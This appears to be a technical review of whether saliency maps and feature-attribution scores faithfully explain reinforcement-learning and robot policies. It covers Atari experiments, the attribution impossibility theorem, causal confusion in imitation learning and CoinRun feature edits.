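The term "fat-hand" comes from the causality literature and describes an experimenter who means to change one thing but changes others too. Most saliency methods distort the image, whereas testing a claim about tunnels requires a semantics-preserving change, such as moving the tunnel elsewhere on the screen. However, a change that preserves the concept for a person may not preserve it for the policy. If a policy has only encountered tunnels on one side, it may not represent a mirrored tunnel as the same kind of thing, though a person would.

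### Tunnels, scores and enemies

The policies in the experiments were small convolutional networks trained for 40 million iterations with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Atrey and colleagues made gradient, blurring and object-masking saliency maps for each policy.

In Breakout, the saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks were shifted left and grew when they were shifted right. Because the paddle was on the right, a further test also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and another mirrored the ball, paddle and bricks together. Neither test restored the original pattern around the tunnel. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position, and the map did not support the idea that the policy aims at tunnels in general. The policy may still have learned to aim at tunnels where it usually made them.

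The second case concerns Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a series of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Perhaps the policy used the score as a guide to its position along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues manipulated the display in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They set it to a random number between 1 and 200 at similar intervals.
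- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The experiment used 50 samples over the first 1,000 time steps. Reward fell by differing amounts, usually because the player died early, and it fell most when the displayed numbers no longer followed any order. The saliency of the display hardly changed. For object masking, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so even the strongest of these correlations accounts for under 8 per cent of the variance. The correlation was between 0.26 and 0.29 for gradients, and close to zero or slightly negative for blurring.

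The main text describes the object-masking correlations as insignificant for all but one manipulation, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. This discrepancy matters little because successive time steps are not independent observations and the correlations are weak either way. When a player died, Atrey and colleagues set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps, which links lost reward to lost saliency and may have artificially produced part of the correlation.

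The Amidar map was right in one respect, though the result is often read as showing that it was wrong. It marked the score as an input that influences the policy, and tampering with the score did harm the policy's play. But the map could not show how the policy used the score. A score that counts down and a score that jumps at random were about equally salient, and their different effects were visible only in the policy's behaviour.

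The third hypothesis was that enemies become salient when they come close because the policy has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of one episode, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its object-masking saliency ranged from −0.298 to 0.119 across the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer or farther, the correlations shrank to between −0.063 and 0.039.

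The blurring maps in their appendix illustrate the danger better. In ordinary play, all five enemies had somewhat higher saliency when they were near, and anyone watching the episode could have noticed this. The correlations between distance and saliency ranged from −0.19 to −0.32. Under intervention, only one enemy kept a detectable correlation, of −0.126. Distance and saliency had mostly varied together for some other reason, although the samples for the other four enemies were smaller and could have hidden a modest effect.

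These experiments show that a plausible reading of a saliency map can be wrong, but not how often. Atrey and colleagues tested only three hypotheses, chosen because they were popular or striking, on two deterministic games and one network design. The hypotheses also relied on concepts chosen by people, such as "tunnel" and "enemy". If a policy divides the screen into features that have no everyday name, a failed test of these concepts is little evidence about whether the map identified those features correctly. Later work has been slow to broaden the evidence. In 2025, Saulières listed 32 saliency-map methods, found that most had been tested on Atari games, and referred readers to the 2020 study by Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis.

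### Do the maps match the network?

A conclusion drawn from a saliency map can fail because people read too much into an accurate map, or because the map misrepresents the network. Huber and colleagues examined the second possibility in 2021. They trained deep Q-learning policies on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states from each game.

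They first applied a parameter-randomisation check, which Julius Adebayo and colleagues had devised for image classifiers in 2018. The experimenter replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and draws a new map after each step. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a lot. If it stays the same, it cannot explain the network's decision. Passing the check proves little, because a map can depend on the parameters and still rank the inputs wrongly.

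Most of the methods passed. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues did poorly on the output layer, which most directly influences the choice of action. Huber and colleagues found the cause by changing one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with a black patch made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes over all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. LIME also did poorly on one of three similarity measures, but this probably doesn't indicate a fault in the method. That measure is sensitive to edges, and the edges of LIME's patches stay in place whatever the network computes.

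The other test measures whether changing the highest-ranked pixels changes the output. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and if the map is good, the output falls quickly. In an insertion test, the experimenter starts with an entirely black or random image, uncovers the highest-ranked pixels first, and measures how quickly the output recovers. The area under the resulting curve is the map's score. Huber and colleagues used only insertion because deletion too closely resembles how perturbation methods make their maps. They uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the frame, and separately tracked the action value Q, as a measure of how good the state is, and the advantage of the chosen action.

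Their averages for Pac-Man include a baseline that uncovers pixels in random order:

| Map | Q, black start | Advantage, black start | Q, random start | Advantage, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square patches | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Grey square patches | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black patches | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurring | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
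| Greydanus and colleagues' blurring | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random order | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

Simple patches did best at finding what determines the value of the state, and SARFA did best at finding what favours the chosen action, as its design would suggest. The exception was Breakout, where LIME did best on most measures.

The colour of the patch mattered as much as the method. Black patches scored 3.08 when the test began with a black image but 0.54, worse than a random order, when it began with random pixels. Grey patches showed the opposite pattern. On Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random order narrowly beat every method in the original comparison when the test started from random pixels and measured advantage. These conditions favoured the methods, because Huber and colleagues had searched 4,918 parameter settings for those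 that did well on the same kind of test. Scores also often varied between states by as much as the average itself, so a good average is weak evidence that the map for a particular decision is reliable.

Insertion scores cannot settle which map is correct, because they too depend on a choice of replacement. Checking a map directly requires a system whose workings are known in advance. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it, and matched the original exactly on 64 games. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere because the cannon's position passes through a whole-number index. A gradient map would wrongly suggest that the joystick has no effect on the screen. When the position is smoothed, the whole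 gradient falls on the edges of the cannon. Maier and colleagues have so far explained only the console and not a policy that plays on it, so their work shows that attributions can be checked against a known answer but does not yet rank attribution methods.

### Saliency as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring what a policy might be doing, provided that experiments then test the idea. The best support for this view comes from Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up the saliency on each object over a fixed set of 50 inputs and tracked these totals throughout training, instead of interpreting single heatmaps.

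One comparison in Breakout covered ten policies from each of four learning algorithms. Policies trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action values, ended with about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks. For A2C and PPO, which learn action probabilities directly, the figure was about 20 per cent. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached similar final scores of around 400 points, so scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

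Beylier and colleagues then recoloured the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN policies lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO policies performed as before. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above it, which together cover a similar number of pixels, and none of the policies performed worse. The difference in saliency also appeared with three other attribution methods.

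This conclusion from saliency maps survived an experiment, largely because of the experiment's design. All the policies saw the same frames, so an object's size or brightness could not explain the differences between policies. The control ruled out the possibility that any change to the picture would make the DQN policies fail. However, recolouring is a distortion in the 2020 study's terms. It shows that these policies depended on how the bricks looked, but not what they used the bricks for. The A2C and PPO policies also had a fifth of their saliency on the bricks but lost no performance, so the risk was not proportional to the saliency score.

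In a second experiment, which came closer to explaining a choice, Beylier and colleagues added another ball to Pong. In one version of the game this ball earned no reward, but policies trained on that version kept some saliency on it. In 100 trials where a policy could reach either ball but not both, policies most often went for the ball with more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this.

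The case for using saliency maps to generate hypotheses is still incomplete, because maps save effort mainly when there are too many inputs to test one by one. Beylier and colleagues tracked only four objects in Breakout, and recolouring each in turn would have revealed the dependence on bricks without a map. When there are many inputs, missing one also does more harm, because nobody will run an experiment on an input the map left dark. A gradient map would leave the joystick in Space Invaders dark, for example.

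### Robots that follow instructions

The same questions arise again with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Researchers often explain these models with attention maps. *WorldGuide* (2026), for example, claims "strong immunity to visual distractor noise" for the model it introduces, on the evidence that the model's attention falls on the objects it has to handle and hardly at all on walls and countertops.

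Tests on other models show why that inference is risky. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, examined two such policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA, on simulated household tasks. On the longest tasks, about 60 per cent of the attention from actions to the image fell on the robot and the relevant objects. They then hid parts of the image and measured how often the robot still completed its task. Without any masking, the average success rates over four groups of tasks were 87 per cent for π0.5 and 70 per cent for OpenVLA. The table gives the percentage points lost, for three ways of covering each region:

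| Region hidden | π0.5: background colour | π0.5: black | π0.5: mosaic | OpenVLA: background colour | OpenVLA: black | OpenVLA: mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 76 | 46 | 29 | 48 | 16 | 14 |
| Gripper | 53 | 7 | 12 | 52 | 9 | 35 |
| Robot without gripper | 7 | 5 | 3 | 47 | 48 | 40 |
| Background | – | 25 | 8 | – | 30 | 3 |

The attention maps correctly showed that the target object matters, but they were a poor guide to what else did. Blacking out the background, which received the smaller share of attention, lowered performance by 25 to 30 points. Hiding the robot's body but not its gripper hardly affected π0.5's performance and ruined OpenVLA's, although the two policies had similar amounts of attention on the robot and objects combined.

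How the object is covered matters here, as it did in Atari. π0.5 lost 53 points when the gripper was painted in the background colour, but only 7 when it was painted black. A black shape still reveals where the gripper is, so the policy seems to need the gripper's position much more than its appearance. That conclusion requires both results. The loss from blacking out the background also has more than one possible explanation, because a scene with no surroundings is very unlike anything in training, and a mosaic that kept the rough layout did much less harm.

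Shi and colleagues also provide a modern counterpart to the Breakout tunnel. When the instruction was to turn on the stove and put a moka pot on it, the policy's attention moved from the stove to the pot as the task progressed. But when the instruction named a different object, the robot often carried on with the original task. Changing "moka pot" to "frypan" cut success from 75 to 30 per cent, while other substitutions had little effect. The timing of the attention is therefore weak evidence that the policy was following the words, because the policy could equally have learned the usual order of movements for a familiar scene.

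Maps built from interventions do better than attention maps, but only moderately. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blur random parts of the camera images and score each region by how much the predicted action changes. They tested these maps on π0.5 in 1,000 episodes by altering regions that should not matter, such as walls and distractor objects. A faithful map should change more when the action changes more. For three types of alteration, the correlations between the two changes were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 with the blurring maps and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 with attention, so attention was also informative by this standard. The comparison somewhat favours the blurring maps, because they are themselves computed from changes in the action.

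Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the strongest saliency fell on these irrelevant regions. Across 41 tasks, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with the robot's success rate, the strongest of five correlations they obtained with different cut-offs. More than half of the tasks were new to the policy, and unfamiliar tasks might both lower success and scatter the saliency, so the irrelevant regions may not have caused the failures. However, an intervention study called AGRA, cited in *ActGaze* (2026), found that such regions can influence the action. *ActGaze* uses the results of interventions to train where a policy looks.

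In at least one recent case, a gradient map and an experiment agreed. *See like a Robot* (2026) describes a policy that receives a grid of three-dimensional coordinates alongside its camera images. The gradients were largest on the target object. Masking the coordinates of the target and the robot lowered success on eight pick-and-place tasks. Moving the same mask to an irrelevant part of the scene left success at 51.5 per cent, and hiding an equal number of scattered points left it at 52.5 per cent, so the size of the mask alone does not explain the drop. The experiment supports the claim that the policy relies on those coordinates over a whole task, but it does not show why the policy made any single movement.

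## Can attribution scores predict what the policy would do if an input changed?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that using attribution scores to predict the effect of changing an input can be no better than guessing. Many people take a large positive score to mean that raising the input would raise the output, and a score near 0 to mean that changing the input would do little. If these inferences were reliable, they could replace the slower experiment of hiding an object and running the robot again. The theorem covers integrated gradients and Shapley values, and its proof relies on properties usually considered strengths of these methods.

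### The user's question as a test

A robot might measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and turn it into a brake score. With an obstacle 2 metres away, an engineer wants to predict from the attribution scores alone whether the brake score would rise or fall if the obstacle came a little closer. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test, in which the engineer applies a rule to the attribution scores and answers "rises" or "falls".

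Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Its sensitivity is the probability that it answers "rises" when the brake score does rise, and its specificity is the probability that it answers "falls" when the brake score falls. Each is calculated for the policy on which the rule does worst. An engineer who ignores the scores and answers "rises" 70 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Any other way of guessing also gives two numbers that add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on the scores can do better:

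specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

### What the theorem requires

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output over the baseline:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where X is drawn from the baseline distribution, which for integrated gradients is usually a single point. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' scores.

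These properties largely determine the scores when a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ). If the method also gives 0 to any input that a function ignores, the score of input j must be gⱼ(xⱼ) − E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)]. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove the basic case, a function of one input with a single baseline point. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with independent replacement both give scores of this form.

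There are two further assumptions. The class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the actual input places no real limit on its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this. The baseline must also include inputs outside the region the question is about. For example, a baseline of ordinary driving situations meets this condition if the question is about an obstacle between 1 and 3 metres away.

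The second assumption also shows that the sum of complete scores is exactly the difference in the policy's output if every input moved to the baseline point at once. The scores may not predict the effect of smaller changes, or of changes to only some of the inputs.

### How one score can fit opposite behaviours

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the actual input but have identical scores. Suppose the robot's distance readings are spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres, and its brake score at 2 metres is 3. In a careful policy, the brake score rises by 1 for every metre the obstacle comes closer, anywhere between 3 metres and 1 metre. In a reversed policy it falls by 1 instead. Both policies have an average brake score of 3 over this stretch, which makes up a fifth of all cases. Let the brake score be some constant c at all other distances. The overall average is then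 0.2 × 3 + 0.8c, and completeness fixes the attribution to distance at

3 − (0.6 + 0.8c) = 2.4 − 0.8c

| Brake score at all other distances | Attribution, careful policy | Attribution, reversed policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.25 | −1 | −1 |

One can give either policy any attribution by choosing c. Steep ramps would work as well as the sudden jumps at 1 and 3 metres, with slightly different constants. If a policy with several inputs is a sum of such functions, one can set each input's score separately.

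The inequality follows because the engineer's rule receives the same score from both policies, so it outputs "rises" with the same probability p for both. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p. The brake score doesn't help, because it is 3 in both cases.

### An ordinary function with a misleading score

The sign of an attribution score can mislead even when the function isn't contrived. Take f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, with a baseline whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is 0.6. The output is 1 − 1 = 0, and the average output over the baseline is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. With only one input, completeness makes the attribution 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. But raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11. The score is negative because the output at x = 1 is below the baseline average, which doesn't determine whether the output rises or falls as x increases.

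Bilodeau and colleagues also consider how often this happens in a family of such functions. For f(x) = ax² − x with the same baseline, the attribution at x = 1 is 0.4a − 1, which is positive only if a is above 2.5. The slope there is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above 0.5. So for every a between 0.5 and 2.5, the attribution is negative although raising the input would raise the output. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 30 per cent of the time.

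The error rate depends on the baseline, even when the function and the question stay the same. If the baseline is the single point 0, the attribution is a − 1, the misleading range shrinks to values of a between 0.5 and 1, and the sign is misleading about 15 per cent of the time.

Even in a linear model, an input can have a negative attribution score when increasing it would raise the output. The warehouse robot's brake score contains the term 2 × (obstacle near), and an obstacle is near half the time. In an empty aisle, the obstacle input is 0 and its Shapley value with independent replacement is 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1, but setting the input to 1 would raise the brake score by 2. The Shapley value is negative because the input is below its average. Someone who knows that the model is linear can recover the coefficient by dividing the Shapley value by −0.5, the difference between the input and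 its average.

### Trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst case, so its practical importance depends on how well the scores work on ordinary networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on networks trained on tabular and image data, using two tasks. The first was recourse, which means working out which way to change a feature to get a better outcome. The second was detecting spurious features by inferring from the scores whether the network's output depended on a given feature.

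On tabular data, simple methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input did better than the complete and linear ones. This fits the theory, because those methods don't depend on the model's behaviour far from the input. On images, all the methods were close to chance. The theorem cannot fully explain that result, since it includes methods that are not complete. These experiments used classifiers and predictors rather than policies, so they are a reason for caution about policies but don't provide an error rate for them.

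### When the chosen action changes

Even exact attribution scores can fail to show whether a policy would have acted differently, which is usually what people want to know. The scores often explain the value of the chosen action, Q(s, a). But a policy that picks the highest-valued action switches when another action's value becomes higher, which depends on the margin, the chosen action's value minus the next-best action's value.

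The following made-up policies all brake. An input's score is how much the value of braking falls when we set that input to its baseline value and leave the rest unchanged.

| Policy | Value of braking | Value of driving on | Score | Margin | Action afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 → 2 | 7 → 0 | 6 | 1 → 2 | brake |
| B | 8 → 2 | 5 → 3 | 6 | 3 → −1 | drive on |
| C | 8 → 7.5 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 → −0.3 | drive on |

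Policies A and B have the same score, but only B changes its action. A's preference for braking becomes stronger. Policy C has a score of only 0.5, but it changes its action because its decision was already close. Ranking inputs by their scores on Q would put C's input far below A's.

By linearity, the attribution of a difference between two outputs is the difference between their attributions, so one can subtract the scores for driving on from those for braking. This gives −1 for policy A, 4 for B and 0.5 for C. The result exceeds the original margin only in B and C, which are the two policies that switch. With more than two actions, one has to check the margin over every alternative, because the third-best action may overtake both of the others.

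The subtraction works in the table because each score is the exact effect of one particular change. A Shapley value is an average over many combinations of the other inputs, so comparing it with the margin does not guarantee a correct prediction. The impossibility theorem also applies to the margin, as it does to any other output.

The same distinction arises in work on language models. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks a model's internal components by how much they contribute to an answer. The standard benchmark for such rankings measures the difference between the logits of two answers while the experimenter replaces the lower-ranked components. This difference has no upper limit, so a very large value at one stage can hide a failure at another. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure of how often the original answer still has the higher logit.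 The logit difference still helps detect partial effects too small to change the answer.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The obvious objection to the theorem is that nobody trains a network to behave strangely at all distances except the relevant ones. Training favours some functions over others, so a practitioner may reasonably expect a driving policy to behave less strangely than the examples in the proof. The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* makes a related case against "explainability perfectionism", the view that one should not use a method until its theory is complete.

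This objection is sound as far as it goes, but it requires the user to know more about the model. In the quadratic family, a user who knows the baseline and that the model has the form ax² − x can solve 0.4a − 1 = −0.6 to get a = 1, then calculate that the slope at x = 1 is positive. The score, whose negative sign is misleading on its own, now gives a complete answer, but most of that answer comes from prior knowledge of the model that the score does not contain.

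Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turn this point into a general theory in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with the functions that the user considers possible and that give the observed output at the input in question, then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less flexible than the starting set, which takes more than ruling out a few individual functions. Flexibility here means how well the functions in a set can fit random labels of +1 and −1 (Rademacher complexity).

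By this standard, Shapley values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The scores for one input depend only on the model's average output and its values at points that share at least one coordinate with that input. A deep enough tree can fit any values at a finite set of other points, using tiny regions that contain none of the points the scores depend on, and still have the required average. The result extends to sums of deep trees that each use one coordinate, even though Shapley values recover each tree's contribution exactly there. The scores become informative if the tree's depth has a known limit.

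Gradients do predict the effects of infinitesimal changes, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to them because they are not complete. If the gradient is positive, a small enough increase in the input will raise the output, but the gradient does not indicate how small the increase has to be. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with functions that stay within a tiny error of a straight line but have steep ripples along it. The gradient at any point then depends on the ripple and gives no information about the line. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative over all differentiable functions but become informative if the function's slope and the slope's rate of change are both bounded.

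Such limits turn a gradient into a prediction with a stated range. If the slope changes by at most δ per unit, then for an increase of t,

f(x + t) − f(x) ≥ t × f′(x) − δt²/2

For x² − x at x = 1, the slope is 1 and δ is 2, so any increase in x of less than 1 must raise the output. A limit on the slope of a policy's margin gives a similar guarantee. If the margin is 6 and can't change by more than 2 per metre, moving an obstacle by less than 3 metres can't change the action. These guarantees come from the limits, which someone has to establish for the particular policy.

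Complete and linear scores also become more useful the closer a model is to linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau study methods that have these two properties and also give 0 to ignored inputs. They show that for smooth models, each score equals the gradient times the input's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If similar models receive similar scores, the remainder is bounded by a quantity proportional to the number of inputs and to the model's greatest curvature, so it is 0 for a linear model. The bound may be too loose to be useful for a policy that reads thousands of pixels.

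### Replies that change the method

Arora and colleagues argue that their method escapes the theorem because they don't derive its scores from completeness and linearity. It learns the scores by trial. At each step it picks a random number k, mostly preserves the k highest-scoring components, and blends the others towards the values they take on a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores to keep the model's original answer as intact as possible. Only the order of the scores matters, and the user decides what counts as success. On the public leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95.

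This is a fair reply to the theorem, and it follows a recommendation by Bilodeau and colleagues to optimise directly for the task. However, avoiding the impossibility result does not guarantee accurate predictions, because the ranking is trained to work on average over a set of prompts and for one kind of replacement. An engineer with a different question about a single decision would need to train for that question or test it separately.

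The theorem concerns what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Some later work misstates what it rules out. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy both.

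Caraker and colleagues prove another impossibility result, with a computer-checked proof in the language Lean. If two inputs are strongly correlated, retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse their order of importance. No ranking can then at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in a definite order. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68 per cent. They propose averaging the scores of 25 or more retrained models, which makes reversals rare but leaves interchangeable inputs tied. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so an engineer who wants to know how one deployed policy would respond to a change needs the scores of that policy, whichever of the correlated inputs it relies on.

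### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs until the answer is clear. The engineer with the braking robot can feed the policy distances of 1.9 metres, 1.8 metres and so on, and record the brake scores. The careful and reversed policies, which no attribution could tell apart, differ at the first query. The engineer can also record the chosen action instead of its value, which removes the problem with margins.

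The method needs no access to the network's internals, and it is not necessarily slower than attribution, since estimating Shapley values also takes many runs. The number of runs depends on the question and can grow exponentially with the number of inputs involved. If ten values per input are enough, a question about one input takes ten runs, but a question about every combination of values for six inputs takes a million.

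Queries also cover only the tested values, so predicting the policy's output between them requires an assumption about the model. If the brake score can't change by more than 2 per metre, testing every 10 centimetres determines it to within 0.1 across the range. Without such a limit, the policy might do something quite different at an untested value such as 1.85 metres.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose that whoever provides an explanation should also establish when it holds. In their example, an automated system rejects a loan applicant for lack of savings and advises her to save 100 Deutschmarks. She might assume that saving more would also work, or that the advice will still apply if she changes jobs. Both assumptions can be false when the model is complicated. The explanation card for this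 decision states that any amount above 100 marks is enough as long as she does not open a checking account, and that a new job or more dependants could change the result.

The model in this example is a decision tree, which divides its inputs into boxes with known edges, so the provider can calculate the range exactly. For a policy that reads camera images, finding a range wide enough to be useful is much harder, and the provider may be able to list only the changes that someone has tested.

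## Does attribution expose a policy that relies on the wrong cue?

An explanation card can list only the changes that someone has tested, and people don't test for cues they don't suspect. Attribution is supposed to help by exposing these cues. If a policy relies on something irrelevant, its saliency map should highlight an unexpected part of the input, which gives the developer a reason to investigate. A spurious cue is an input that accompanied the right action in training but wasn't a reason for it. Imitation learning easily produces such cues because the expert's own actions leave traces in what the policy observes.

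### The brake lamp on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two policies learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. One gets images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the recorded actions well, but only the policy without the dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the lamp is lit.

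A hypothetical recording shows why training does not correct this. Suppose 1,000 frames contain ten stops, the driver holds the brake for 20 frames at each stop, and the lamp shows whether the brake was down in the previous frame. A policy that copies the lamp is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it ends, so it agrees with the driver on 98 per cent of frames. When the policy drives by itself, the lamp starts dark, so the policy does not brake and the lamp stays dark.

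De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, or causal confusion. The policy fails because it relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions but does not cause them. The characteristic symptom is that giving the policy more information makes it perform worse. Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the problem, because the expert was driving in those too and the same correlation holds.

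They reproduced the effect on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and on three Atari games. For each task, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action in the observation. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the symbol predicted the expert's actions better but played worse than the one that didn't.

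De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, in the video game GTA V. One policy saw the car's past positions and the other did not:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
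| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

This is what causal confusion would produce, although the experiment did not establish which part of the history misled the policy.

### Choosing causes by trial

The remedy of de Haan and colleagues does not use attribution. It assumes that the observation X consists of n separate factors, each of which either influences the expert or does not. That gives 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs, and each can be written as a list G of n ones and zeros. A single network learns a policy for all of them:

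π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Multiplying by G zeroes the factors that the graph leaves out, and the second input marks which ones are missing. G varies at random during training.

The experimenter cannot tell from the recordings which graph is right, so they pick one, run its policy for an episode and record the return. A linear regression on these returns gives each factor a weight, and graphs whose factors have a higher total weight are more likely to be tried next. In the driving example, policies that use the lamp would fail to stop, so the lamp's weight would fall. Alternatively, the experimenter can ask the expert what to do in the states where the candidate policies disagree most.

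On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies for tens of episodes selected the correct causes and brought the reward close to what a policy that never saw the previous action earned. On Pong and UpNDown, the method matched a policy with the same image encoder and no symbol on the screen. Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games.

The factors have to be separate for this to work well. When de Haan and colleagues used a random rotation to mix the three MountainCar inputs, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Camera images first require training an encoder to separate the factors.

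Better analysis of the recordings cannot replace acting in the environment. A standard causal-discovery algorithm checks whether a factor still carries information about the action once the past is known. In MountainCar, the two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action, and the previous action carried 0.65. Given the past, all three fell below 0.03 bits, because the past almost completely determines the present state. The algorithm would therefore identify none of them as a cause of the expert's actions.

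### A hint planted in the game

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps would reveal that a policy relies on the wrong cue. In three Atari games, they added a row of pixels to the top of each frame that encoded a strong expert policy's most likely move. They trained one policy to imitate the expert from these frames, and a control policy from frames where the added pixels were random. Both policies reached human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference between them in all three games.

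They then showed 31 students videos of the two policies playing Breakout and asked which policy had the more robust strategy. With plain videos, 35.5 per cent chose the control policy. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1 per cent chose it, and 67.7 per cent said that the other policy mainly used the hint pixels.

This is the best direct evidence that maps help people notice a wrong cue, but the conditions were favourable. The hint was a visible mark with no role in the game, and the students could compare the policy with a clean one, yet a quarter of them still chose the policy that relied on the hint. Everyone also saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may have come from watching twice.

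Greydanus and colleagues also report a flaw that nobody had planted. Their Pong policy often won with a shot its opponent could not return. While the policy set up this shot, the saliency map highlighted the policy's own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. They inferred that the policy had memorised a sequence of moves that works against this predictable opponent. They did not test the policy against a different opponent. The map also left out the policy's memory of earlier frames, so the policy could still have been using information about the ball stored there.

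### Predictions that could fail

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) checked their attributions more strictly. They studied a policy for CoinRun, a game in which the player runs past buzzsaws and enemies to a coin at the end of the level. They used integrated gradients to score a hidden layer's contributions to the policy's estimate of success, then grouped the scores into a few features. Some features responded to recognisable things such as buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left.

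If the labels are right, removing one feature should make the policy collide with that kind of object and leave its other skills intact. Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights accordingly and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
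| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The predictions held, and the small rise for right-moving enemies is unsurprising because enemies can change direction. But when Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the original policy failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them, far more than the edited policy did when they were visible. Even with further edits, they could make the policy no more than about half blind to buzzsaws without harming its other abilities. The policy therefore had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the attributions had not revealed.

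The same method exposed some mistakes that nobody had suspected. At one moment the estimated chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 per cent, and the attribution showed that the network had mistaken a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Hilton and colleagues found this frame by searching for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the policy had estimated, rather than by browsing heatmaps. They then used attribution to explain what they found.

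### Suspected and unsuspected cues

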